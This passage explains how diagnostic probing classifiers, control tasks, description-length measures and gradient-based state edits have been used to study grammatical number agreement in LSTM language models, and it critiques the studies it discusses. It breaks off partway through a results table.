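A cruder rule, which ignores the brackets and gives each number the sign of the operator directly before it, would produce errors in the same place. It gets every left-branching expression right, but computes ( 5 − ( 2 − 3 ) ) as 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 when the answer is 6. The classifier recovered the cumulative sign so well that the GRU can't have relied on this rule alone, but sometimes using it would explain the misfit. The network's own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the running total may have been hard to decode there because the network had failed to compute it.

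A milder discrepancy was that the cumulative total the classifier recovered drifted a little at every symbol, though it should stay constant at brackets and operators. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the network takes in each number gradually. These discrepancies can occur even with a correlation of 0.95, which is a reason to split the test data by type before trusting an average.

### Number in the Gulordava network

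Giulianelli and colleagues' study of number agreement includes such a split, between sentences where the network got the verb right and those where it got it wrong. Hupkes and Zuidema supervised the project, which applied diagnostic classifiers to the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues released.

The training data were 1,000 Wikipedia sentences from the 2016 agreement corpus. All of them had exactly five words between the subject and the verb, at least one word before the subject and at least one after the verb. Some had attractors and some did not. (The code for this dataset in the 2018 paper denotes sentences without attractors, but the accompanying text describes an unrestricted set, and Hupkes's thesis corrects the code.)

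For each word, Giulianelli and colleagues stored the hidden state, the cell state and the values of the forget, input and output gates in both layers, which gave ten vectors per word. They labelled every vector with the grammatical number of the sentence's main verb and trained a separate classifier for each combination of layer and component. A sentence of this kind has at least nine words, so each classifier was trained on at least 9,000 vectors. They don't state which type of classifier they used.

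They aimed for 100 test sentences that the language model got right and 100 that it got wrong. Suitable failures were scarce, so some test sets were smaller, but all had at least 50 sentences. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy, averaged over word positions and over several test sets with five to seven words between subject and verb.

| Component | Layer 1, right verb | Layer 1, wrong verb | Layer 2, right verb | Layer 2, wrong verb |
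|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74 | 57 | 90 | 62 |
| Cell state | 76 | 58 | 91 | 65 |
| Forget gate | 69 | 55 | 86 | 61 |
| Input gate | 68 | 56 | 86 | 60 |
| Output gate | 69 | 56 | 87 | 60 |

The number is much easier to decode from the second layer than from the first. This makes sense for a network that usually predicts the right verb, because its prediction depends directly on the second layer's hidden state.

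The accuracy of 86 or 87% for the second layer's gates is harder to interpret. Hupkes finds it somewhat surprising, given what gates are for. But the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so information in that state can leak into them. A gate could reflect the subject's number without playing any part in processing it. The arithmetic paper had already advised care with gates, since the network uses their values only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step. A linear classifier may therefore be unsuitable for them, but a more flexible one may pick up features that the network doesn't use.

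In the second layer's cell state, the classifiers' accuracy is 91% on sentences where the network chose the right verb and 65% on those where it chose the wrong one. This drop looks like evidence that the classifiers read something connected with the choice of verb, but part of it follows from how the sentences were selected. At the last word before the verb, the network's output layer is in effect a linear classifier for number, and the "wrong" sentences are by definition the ones where it gives the wrong result. Any diagnostic classifier with similar weights will also do badly on them at that word. The selection has no such automatic effect at the start of the sentence, so it matters at which word the accuracies begin to differ.

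For both groups of sentences, accuracy was highest at or just after the subject and again at the verb, where the word itself usually shows the number, and it fell in between. When the network went on to predict the right verb, the second layer's accuracy recovered after this drop. When the network failed, it did not recover, and the two groups diverged at the attractor. Sentences without an attractor showed no such divergence. Accuracy was above chance even before the subject. Hupkes suspects that earlier words indicate the number, as "a" does before a singular noun.

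Hidden states can still contain a good deal of number information when the network fails. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports a similar split for a bidirectional LSTM that learned to recover the suffixes of Basque words. Classifiers with two hidden layers predicted number with 95.0% accuracy for words whose suffix the network got right, against a baseline of 67.3% for always choosing the more common number. For words whose suffix it got wrong, a classifier still reached 74.7%. The Basque study trained this classifier on the failures, while Giulianelli and colleagues trained theirs on sentences in general and tested them on the failures, so their classifiers will miss any information that the failing states hold in an unusual form.

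### Testing a classifier at other words

A related weakness is that a single classifier for all word positions relies on one encoding of number that works everywhere, while the network may encode number one way at the subject and another way three words later. This could explain the low accuracy in mid-sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that the network often gets the verb right, so it must retain the subject's number through those words in some form.

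To investigate this, they borrowed a technique from neuroscience. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe how to train a separate classifier on brain recordings from each moment after a stimulus and test each classifier at every moment. The resulting table of accuracies is called a temporal generalisation matrix. With $T$ moments it has $T \times T$ entries, and the diagonal shows the accuracy of each classifier at the moment it was trained on.

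A toy network shows what the other entries add. Suppose its state has two coordinates. At word 0, the subject, it stores the number in the first coordinate, as +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and leaves the second at zero. From word 1 on it keeps the number in the second coordinate and leaves the first at zero. If half of the test sentences are plural, linear classifiers would give these accuracies:

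| | Tested at word 0 | Tested at word 1 | Tested at word 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at word 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Trained at word 1 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained at word 2 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

Decoding is perfect along the whole diagonal, so the diagonal alone doesn't show that the code changes. The rest of the matrix shows that the code changes between words 0 and 1 and is stable afterwards. King and Dehaene found both patterns in recordings of brain activity from people listening to sounds. From roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds after an unexpected sound, classifiers could detect that it was unexpected, but each one worked only for a short time, as if the information were passing through a chain of different brain states. The later response to a rare melody gave a square block of high accuracies, which indicates a code that persists.

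Accuracy can also fall far below 50%. If the toy network reversed the sign of its second coordinate at word 2, the classifier trained on word 1 would always be wrong there, even though the state would still contain the number in full. In a vision study cited by King and Dehaene, a classifier trained at the onset of an image to detect its position performed below chance when the image disappeared, apparently because the same pattern of activity returned with its polarity reversed.

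Giulianelli and colleagues built their matrix from sentences with five words between subject and verb and one attractor, three words after the subject. In "The keys to the cabinet over there are", for example, "keys" is at position 0, "cabinet" at position 3 and "are" at position 6. They trained one classifier per position on the second layer's cell state and tested each one separately on sentences where the network chose the right verb and sentences where it chose the wrong one.

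When the network was right, the diagonal accuracies were generally high, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The classifiers trained at positions 1 to 5 also worked well at each other's positions, and the one trained at position 4 transferred best. The classifiers trained at the subject and the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues infer that the network has at least two encodings of number, a short-lived "surface" encoding at and around the subject and a longer-lasting "deep" encoding that carries the number through the following words.

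This inference depends on the entries away from the diagonal. Every sentence in the training set has an attractor at position 3, so a classifier trained at that position or later could succeed by detecting the number of the last noun and predicting the opposite. Its high accuracy at positions 4 and 5 would then be no evidence that the network had kept the subject's number. But the classifiers for positions 1 and 2 were trained on states from before the attractor, so they can't have learned this rule. If the attractor's number had replaced the subject's in the same code, they would have done worse than chance at positions 4 and 5. They did well there, so the network kept the subject's number after the attractor in these sentences.

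The case for a separate surface encoding is weaker. A classifier can transfer badly even when the direction that separates plural from singular stays the same. The state after a noun differs from the state after "to" or "the" in many ways unrelated to number. Any of these differences could shift all the scores up or down so far that the classifier predicts the same number for every sentence, which would give an accuracy of about 50%. For this reason, King and Dehaene recommend the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen plural sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means none and 0 means perfect reversal. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC. Giulianelli and colleagues used accuracy, so their matrix doesn't show whether the code is new or shifted.

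They also tried each classifier from position 4 on the other components of the network. The hidden state and cell state of the second layer represented the number best, and in similar ways. The LSTM equations make this similarity likely, because they give each hidden value the same sign as its cell value.

### Sentences that fail from the subject onwards

When the network chose the wrong verb, the diagonal accuracies were lower from the first positions, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that much of the problem starts with how the network encodes the subject. Attractors may therefore cause errors mainly in sentences where the subject's number was weakly encoded to begin with, which differs from what tests on outputs suggest. Because of this finding, the researchers later intervened at the subject.

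It is less clear why the number was weak. Some English nouns, such as "sheep" and "series", have the same form in the singular and plural. Others are too rare for the model's vocabulary, so the network receives only the "unknown" symbol. After such a subject, neither the network nor a classifier has much information about the subject's number, however well the network encodes number in general. Giulianelli and colleagues don't break down the failing sentences by subject noun. If many have such subjects, the early difference reflects a lack of information in the input more than a fault in the encoding.

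### Below chance after the attractor

In the failing sentences, accuracy fell below chance at positions 4 and 5, right after the attractor. Giulianelli and colleagues take this to mean that the network's states no longer contain any information about number. By Hupkes and colleagues' rule for the method, low accuracy does suggest missing information. But with two options, "low" has to mean close to 50%. A classifier that scores 30% is as far from guessing as one that scores 70%, because reversing all its predictions would give a score of 70%.

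Information theory makes the symmetry exact. If singular and plural are equally common and the classifier errs equally often on both, a prediction with accuracy $a$ provides

$$1 + a \log_2 a + (1-a) \log_2 (1-a)$$

bits of information about the subject's number. This is zero when $a$ is 0.5, and about 0.12 when $a$ is either 0.3 or 0.7.

Since the attractor and the subject always differ in number, a classifier that predicts the subject's number correctly 30% of the time predicts the attractor's number correctly 70% of the time. This suggests that the part of the state that normally holds the subject's number now holds the attractor's. The single LSTM unit from the earlier example behaved like this when its gates let in too much of "cabinet", and a classifier that used the sign of the unit's value would have predicted "singular".

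Accuracy can also drop below 50% for less interesting reasons. The failing test sets may contain more sentences of one number than the other. If the classifier predicted "singular" for every blank state and 70% of the subjects were plural, it would score 30% even if all the states were blank. Small samples can also produce low scores. With 50 to 100 sentences, as in the earlier test sets, the standard error near 50% is five to seven percentage points, so a score of 45% could easily be due to chance.

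A more serious complication is how the failing sentences were selected. Suppose the attractor erased the number and left random noise. The network would then choose its verb at random. Sentences where the noise favoured the correct verb would go into one test set, and sentences where it favoured the wrong verb would go into the other. In the second set, the state just before the verb would always point to the wrong number, so a classifier with weights similar to the network's own would score far below chance, even though the attractor's number had no influence on the result.

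Lakretz and colleagues avoided these problems in a study of the same network. They trained a linear classifier at the subject and tested it at each later word of sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", where the second noun is an attractor. They included sentences regardless of which verb the network preferred, used equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and measured AUC. When they left out two units that hold the subject's number throughout, the AUC fell to zero around the second noun. Blank or random states would have given an AUC of 0.5, whereas zero means the classifier ranked the sentences almost perfectly backwards. They conclude that the remaining units encode the number of the last noun.

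This makes the attractor the best explanation for the below-chance scores as well, although Lakretz and colleagues did not examine the failing sentences separately. In most of the hidden state, the last noun's number seems to routinely replace the subject's, whether or not the network predicts the right verb. The failing sentences would then be those in which the few units that normally preserve the subject's number failed to do so, or encoded it too weakly.

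A failing state may hold the attractor's number in one place and a faint trace of the subject's number in another. Training a new classifier on the failing sentences, as the Basque researchers did with their failures, would not show whether it does if every sentence has an attractor, because the classifier could predict the subject's number from the attractor's alone. The training sentences would have to include both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets", so that the last noun no longer predicts the subject's number.

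## What a successful classifier does and does not show

A classifier's ability to read the subject's number from the hidden state does not by itself show that the network represents the number and uses it to choose the verb. That conclusion assumes that the number was already in the state rather than computed by the classifier, that the network encodes the number because it needs to, and that the verb depends on what the classifier reads. Each of these assumptions can fail, although probing remains useful for narrower claims.

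### Control tasks and selectivity

A classifier trains on thousands of labelled examples, which may be enough for it to learn the task from scratch. If the hidden state after a noun identifies the noun, a flexible classifier can memorise that "keys" is plural and "cabinet" is singular. It would then score well even if the network represented the two words as unrelated symbols.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use a control task that a classifier can only solve by memorising. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "keys" might always be labelled "singular" and "cabinet" always "plural". They define selectivity as the classifier's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

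Suppose 90% of the nouns in a test set also occurred in training. A classifier that is only a lookup table gets all of these right and half of the others, for an accuracy of 95%. It also scores 95% on the random labels, so its selectivity is zero. A classifier that relies on one direction in the state that separates plural nouns from singular ones might also score 95% on the real labels, but it would score only about 50% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 45 points.

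Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, a large model built from bidirectional LSTMs. The classifiers assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". The table gives percentages for ELMo's first LSTM layer.

| Classifier | Real tags | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
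| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random labels, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. The extra capacity also seems to have caused errors in names like "Environmental Systems Co.", where this classifier often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear classifier made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger classifier separately detected signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, then combined them itself.

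Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear classifier scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 points. The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that word identity is easier to read there. A classifier reached 96.3% on an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

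In a control task, every occurrence of a word must have the same random label. If each occurrence got a fresh label, no classifier could beat chance on unseen examples, and selectivity would only measure how far the classifier's accuracy on the real task was above chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task more loosely as random labels assigned to inputs.

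Memorising words is less of a problem in the agreement studies. The word "to" follows both singular and plural subjects, so memorising a label for it doesn't help. To succeed by memorising, the classifier would have to recover "keys" from a state several words later and then look up its number. A simple precaution is to train on some nouns and test on others, as Ravichander and colleagues did. Jumelet (2020) built control tasks into *diagNNose*, a software library that also supports LSTMs.

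Control tasks have their own weakness, because a state that identifies a word also determines that word's random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the model itself for the tags. The method was 74.5% accurate on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags, so it appeared to be the least selective method tested. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. High accuracy on a control task can therefore reflect how clearly the state identifies words, as well as how much the classifier can memorise.

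Researchers can also design the control around a different shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of a language model will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For number agreement, the shortcut to rule out is the number of the last noun, which a control that gives words random labels doesn't test for.

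### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a classifier needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Alice sends a small first block of labels uncompressed. She and Bob train identical classifiers on that block, and Alice uses the predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything she has sent and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total length of the message is

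$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j>t_1} \log_2 p_j(y_j \mid h_j),$$

where $t_1$ is the size of the first block and $K$ is the number of possible labels. For each later label $y_j$, $p_j$ is the probability that the current classifier gives it after seeing the state $h_j$. The more confidently the classifier predicts the right label, the fewer bits that label costs.

A message might encode 1,000 labels, each singular or plural. With one network's states, the classifier needs 100 examples before it starts giving the correct label a probability of 0.97. The first 100 labels take one bit each and the other 900 take about 0.044 bits each, for a total of 140 bits. With another network's states, the classifier performs at chance until it has seen 500 examples and then does equally well, so the message takes 522 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but grammatical number is much easier to learn from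 the first network's states.

Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. In the first LSTM layer, accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random labels, and the messages took 96 and 515 kilobits, respectively. In the layer below, which holds ELMo's word vectors, the classifier was less accurate on real tags (93.7%) than on random labels (96.3%), but the real tags still needed the shorter message, at 173 kilobits against 302. A separate method that counts the bits needed to send the classifier's weights gave similar results.

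Voita and Titov found that description length stayed stable across ten classifier settings, which gives it a practical advantage over selectivity. Researchers still use it, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Pareto Probing* (2020) similarly weighs accuracy against the classifier's complexity, because either measure alone can easily mislead. But a short message only means that a property is easy to read. In the earlier toy network, the unused coordinate would give as short a message as the used one.

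### The words already contain the number

In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected to the preference for simple classifiers. Their argument starts from the fact that a network computes its hidden state from the words it has read. The state after word $t$ therefore can't hold more information about the subject's number than those words do:

$$I(\text{number}; h_t) \leq I(\text{number}; \text{words up to } t).$$

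Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one variable provides about another. This result is the data-processing inequality. In "The keys to the cabinet", the word "keys" determines the subject's number. If half of all subjects are plural, the words provide one bit of information about number, and no hidden state can provide more.

A classifier gives a lower limit on how much information a state holds about the label. If its average loss on new sentences is $C$ bits per label, the state holds at least $1 - C$ bits. A loss of 0.3 bits, for example, means that the state holds between 0.7 and 1 bit. A better classifier can only raise the lower limit, so the best choice for measuring this information is the most accurate classifier available, however complex it is.

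On this view, finding the subject's number in a hidden state isn't surprising, since the sentence already contains it. Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring how much more information the state contains about such a property than a simplified version of the state does, such as the vector for the current word without its context. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists this quantity as information gain with respect to a control function.

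This comparison favours the agreement studies. If the test sentences combine singular and plural nouns evenly, the subject's number can't be predicted from the word "cabinet" alone. Any information about it that a classifier finds after "cabinet" must therefore come from earlier words. An LSTM has to carry that information forward in a state of fixed size or lose it, so finding the number there shows that the network has kept it. But the network may not be able to use everything a complex classifier can extract. A state might preserve the number in tiny differences that barely affect the output layer, which is a good reason to consider how easily a classifier can extract information as well as how much it can extract.

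### Number that the task does not need

Networks can also encode information that their training task did not require, as Ravichander and colleagues showed with their encoders trained only on singular subjects. That training set contained 102,452 of the original 392,702 sentence pairs. They made two similar sets, one with only past-tense verbs and one with only singular objects, and compared each kind of encoder with one trained on a same-sized sample of the full data.

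The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for encoders that use the last hidden state of a bidirectional LSTM. A property is "constant" if it never varied in the encoder's training data. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, varied | Pretrained word vectors, constant | Random word vectors, varied | Random word vectors, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
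| Subject number | 81.5 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Object number | 72.7 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 62.0 |

Making a property constant hardly changed how well classifiers could detect it. Starting from random word vectors made a much bigger difference, especially for tense. The encoder trained on singular subjects also scored slightly higher on its own task than its comparison encoder when tested on new pairs with singular subjects (66.2% against 64.2%), so it wasn't simply a worse network.

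If number never varies during training, an encoder is under no pressure to discard it, and differences between singular and plural words could pass through to the final state. But classifiers can also detect an irrelevant property that does vary during training. In a synthetic experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings made of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted the letter *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* was never relevant to the task, yet classifiers could detect it from the hidden states well above chance.

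When the researchers varied the hidden state's size from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the irrelevant *c* was harder to detect in the smaller states. Networks may retain useless information partly because their hidden states have spare capacity.

These experiments rule out probing as a way to find out what information a task requires. Ravichander and colleagues still defend probing for someone who plans to reuse a network's representations for a new task, because what the representations contain matters then, even if the original task didn't require it. Their criticism also applies less directly to grammatical number in a language model, because predicting the next word requires agreement, although the model could still ignore the particular copy of the number information that a classifier reads.

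### Number behind a wrong suffix

A state may also contain the right information when the network's output is wrong. The evidence comes from *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, in which Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg trained a bidirectional LSTM with 150 hidden units to restore suffixes they had removed from Basque noun phrases. Each suffix marks both the noun phrase's number and its case, which indicates its grammatical role. They left the verbs, which agree with up to three noun phrases, unchanged.

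In "Kutxazainek bezeroari liburuak eman dizkiote" ("The cashiers gave the books to the customer"), the verb form "dizkiote" indicates that several people gave several things to one person. The network has to use this to add the suffix "-ek" to the noun for the cashiers, "-ari" to the one for the customer and "-ak" to the one for the books.

The results for case resemble the earlier ones for number. On words where the network chose the right suffix, classifiers identified the case with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for always choosing the most common case. On words where it chose the wrong suffix, new classifiers still reached 69.7%. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg conclude that the state largely encodes the information needed for a correct answer even when the answer is wrong.

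The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. The study gives no baseline for the failures. If the most common case and number were as frequent among the failures as among the successes, the classifiers did only seven or eight points better than always choosing them would. A wrong suffix can also have the right number. If the network puts "-ei" where "-ek" belongs, it gets the case wrong but the plural right, so its output may agree with what the classifier reads. The classifiers also had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of the answers from traces of the verb and the noun, which a control task is meant to detect.

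Still, classifiers can help locate an error. The Basque researchers trained another set to predict whether a noun was grammatically connected to its closest verb. In sentences with "da" ("is"), a linear classifier was right 70.2% of the time when the network had chosen the right suffix and 56.2% when it had not. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.4% overall. This suggests that some errors arise before the output layer, when the network fails to connect noun and verb. The researchers say the difference may indicate a causal relation, but difficult sentences could also cause both failures without one causing the other.

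### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what else a researcher would need to show. Harding also co-wrote the 2018 study of the Gulordava network. The account takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and turns each into a test:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
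- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation can get the property wrong.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, which other philosophers may combine differently.

A successful classifier is enough to establish Information, but establishing Use requires an intervention. The researcher edits the state so that classifiers become less certain about the property, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For instance, after "The man with the children", a network might favor "is" over "are" by 99% to 1%, counting only those two words. If the network uses the subject's number, removing it from the state should bring the split closer to 50% each. If the network switched to "was" instead, its predictions would have changed, but the change would not show that it used number.

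Harding calls this an "ablate" intervention, but it doesn't have to set anything to zero. In the earlier network B, the stored value is 0 for a singular subject and 2 for a plural one, so a classifier is least certain at 1. Network B gives even odds at that value, as network A does at 0. Removing information about number therefore has the same effect on both networks, although setting the stored value to zero does not.

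The edit must also leave other properties alone. If it removes the grammatical number of "man" but also scrambles the network's record of which noun is the subject, the second change could be why the network divides its probability evenly between the verbs. Harding proposes training classifiers for other properties too and checking that their predictions barely change after the edit.

Researchers can use a network's mistakes to test whether its hidden state misrepresents the subject's number. If the network prefers "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", they edit the state until classifiers label it plural, then check whether the network now prefers "are". If it does, this would show that the original state misrepresented the number. If it still prefers "is", the error might lie in how later parts of the network use the state. This test would help diagnose the Basque failures, where a classifier's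 accuracy alone isn't enough to determine what went wrong.

Researchers cannot train every classifier that might resemble the way a network reads its own states, or check an edit's effect on every other property. Harding therefore suggests using several classifiers and comparing an edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size. An experiment that comes closer to the full tests gives stronger support for a claim about representation.

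Some philosophers accept Information and Use but question the rest. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) includes close counterparts to both in its own requirements for beliefs in language models, but finds Misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers Misrepresentation too strong, because the same representation can produce reliable success in one algorithm and reliable failure in another. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which makes the account less general. This objection is reasonable for a theory of representation but hardly affects the agreement experiments, where the task is always the choice of verb.

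Current work still struggles to distinguish the information a model's activations contain from the information the model uses. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a general problem with probing, which interventions can partly address. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) finds the same problem in a newer method that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions usually identify which state is active, but readers tend to take them as explanations of why the model acted. The paper recommends changing what a description refers to and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

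## Editing the hidden state with a classifier's gradient

Giulianelli and colleagues tried an edit of this kind in 2018, five years before Harding set out conditions for such edits. Their classifiers predicted the subject's number from the Gulordava network's activations, and they used the classifiers' weights to change those activations partway through a sentence. The network then processed the rest of the sentence, and they counted how often it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The general approach is now called causal probing, which Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) describe as analysing a model by intervening on its representation of a property.

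### Erased dimensions and a fixed sentiment unit

Researchers had edited neural networks before, in simpler ways. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set one number in a network to zero and measured how much less probable the correct answer became. If $S$ is the negative log-probability of the correct answer and $S_{\neg d}$ is the same quantity with dimension $d$ erased, the importance of $d$ is the average over all examples of

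$$\frac{S_{\neg d} - S}{S}.$$

If the erasure lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8, for example, $S$ rises from 0.105 to 0.223, and the importance is about 1.1. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the scores in the paper only make sense this way round.)

Li and colleagues erased single dimensions only in small feed-forward networks, which label words and carry no state forward. One of the 50 dimensions of GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, dominated almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained the networks, another became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, accuracy did not fall. Erasing a dimension can therefore show whether one trained network relies on it, but another network may perform the same task without it.

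In their recurrent networks, which judged the sentiment of film reviews, Li and colleagues erased whole words instead of parts of the state. The word "masterpiece" had an importance score of 104 in a bidirectional LSTM, 32 in an ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in a simple recurrent network. They suggest that gates help LSTMs focus on such words. The difference could also come partly from dividing by $S$, which is tiny when a network is confident, so even a modest loss of confidence gives a large score.

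Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, edited the state of a recurrent network directly. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. They then fitted sentiment classifiers to its final state and found one unit that could, with a threshold, sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all the units.

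They then had the network generate reviews while they held this unit at 1 or at −1 throughout. The printed samples are mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1. Testing both settings strengthens the design, because merely damaging the network would not produce praise at one setting and complaints at the other. But Radford and colleagues offer only sample texts as evidence. They don't count how often the sentiment matched the setting or try fixing a different unit, and two of the five "negative" samples open by calling the product great.

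Holding one unit at a chosen value works when that unit carries most of the information. If a network spreads the subject's number over hundreds of units, the researcher has to decide how far to move each one and in which direction. Giulianelli and colleagues decided this using the weights of a linear classifier, which has one weight for every unit.

### One step along the classifier's weights

Their procedure runs as follows:

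1. They train four classifiers to predict the number of the main verb, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state of each layer. The training sentences come from the Wikipedia corpus and have five words between subject and verb, with an attractor three words after the subject.
2. The network reads a test sentence up to and including the subject, and they halt it there.
3. Each classifier reads its own vector and predicts "singular" or "plural".
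4. They compare the prediction with the correct number for that sentence, which gives an error.
5. They compute the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, meaning the direction in which the error grows fastest, and move the activations the opposite way. They multiply the gradient by a step size of 0.5, which they chose by experiment.
6. The network reads the rest of the sentence from the edited state, with no further edits.

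They chose the subject because, in sentences where the network later failed, their classifiers had already found the number hard to read there.

The 2018 paper does not name the error function. Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, a master's thesis that Hupkes supervised, describes the classifiers as linear and the error as binary cross-entropy. On that description, the edit has a simple formula. Let $y$ be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and let $p$ be the probability of "plural" that the classifier computes from its score $w \cdot h + b$. The error is then

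$$L = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The error $L$ changes with the score $w \cdot h + b$ at the rate $p - y$, and the score changes with $h$ at the rate $w$. By the chain rule, the gradient is $(p-y)\,w$. A step of 0.5 against it gives

$$h' = h + 0.5\,(y - p)\,w.$$

The same formula applies to the cell state, with the weights of its own classifier. Every edit to a given vector therefore moves it along one line, the direction of $w$. The subject's grammatical number determines which way the state moves, and the classifier's error determines how far. If the subject is plural, the state moves by 0.01$w$ when the classifier gives "plural" a probability of 0.98, and by 0.49$w$ when it gives 0.02. The edit hardly changes states that the classifier classifies correctly and mainly changes those it misclassifies.

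The step size of 0.5 doesn't by itself show how large the edits were. Replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes the classifier's score by $0.5\,(y-p)\,|w|^2$, where $|w|$ is the length of the weight vector. Doubling that length would quadruple the change in score for the same error. Giulianelli and colleagues call the edits slight but don't report the length of the edits or the weights.

Editing four vectors independently, each with its own classifier, creates another complication. In an unedited LSTM, each hidden value has the same sign as its cell value. Separate edits can make the signs differ, leaving the network with a combination of hidden and cell state that it could never produce by reading a sentence. This is a reason to check that the network otherwise behaves normally, though it does not invalidate the experiment.

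### Equally accurate classifiers, different edits

The toy state with coordinates *a* and *b* shows what the procedure can detect. The network's log-odds of "are" over "is" equal 3*a*, and *b* has no effect on them. Suppose the network has processed a plural subject but encoded it badly, so that both coordinates are −0.2. The log-odds are then −0.6, so the network gives "is" a higher probability than "are".

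A classifier with weights (1, 1) and no constant gives this state a score of −0.4 and a probability of about 0.40 for "plural". The correct label is 1, so the edit adds 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30 to each coordinate, and the state becomes about (0.10, 0.10). The network's log-odds for "are" rise to 0.30, which makes "are" the more likely verb, but the half of the edit applied to *b* has no effect on this result.

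In unedited sentences *a* always equals *b*, so classifiers with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) would make exactly the same predictions as this one. Their edits have very different effects:

| Classifier weights | Probability of "plural" before the edit | State after the edit | Log-odds of "are" after the edit | Preferred verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.40 | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.30 | are |
| (2, 0) | 0.40 | (0.40, −0.20) | 1.20 | are |
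| (0, 2) | 0.40 | (−0.20, 0.40) | −0.60 | is |

Editing the hidden state adds to decoding by identifying the classifier that reads only *b*, which no accuracy score could do. It distinguishes the other two much less well, because both of their edits change "is" to "are". A researcher who saw only the preferred verb would not learn that the first classifier relied equally on a coordinate the network ignores.

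The same reasoning applies to the real network, with one approximation. Let $g$ hold the sensitivity of the verb's final log-odds to each coordinate of the state at the subject, including all the effects that pass through the words in between. For a small edit, the log-odds of "are" change by about

$$0.5\,(y-p)\; w \cdot g.$$

The verb choice moves towards the correct form whenever $w \cdot g$ is positive, so the classifier's direction only has to be less than 90 degrees from the network's. A long enough edit can make up for a poor match.

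### Three sentences out of 41

Giulianelli and colleagues tested the edit on the English sentences that Gulordava and colleagues published. They reported the percentages, and the counts are calculated from those.

| Sentences | Correct without the edit | Correct with the edit | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% | 32, then 35, of 41 |
| Nonce | 70.7% | 75.6% | 261, then 279, of 369 |

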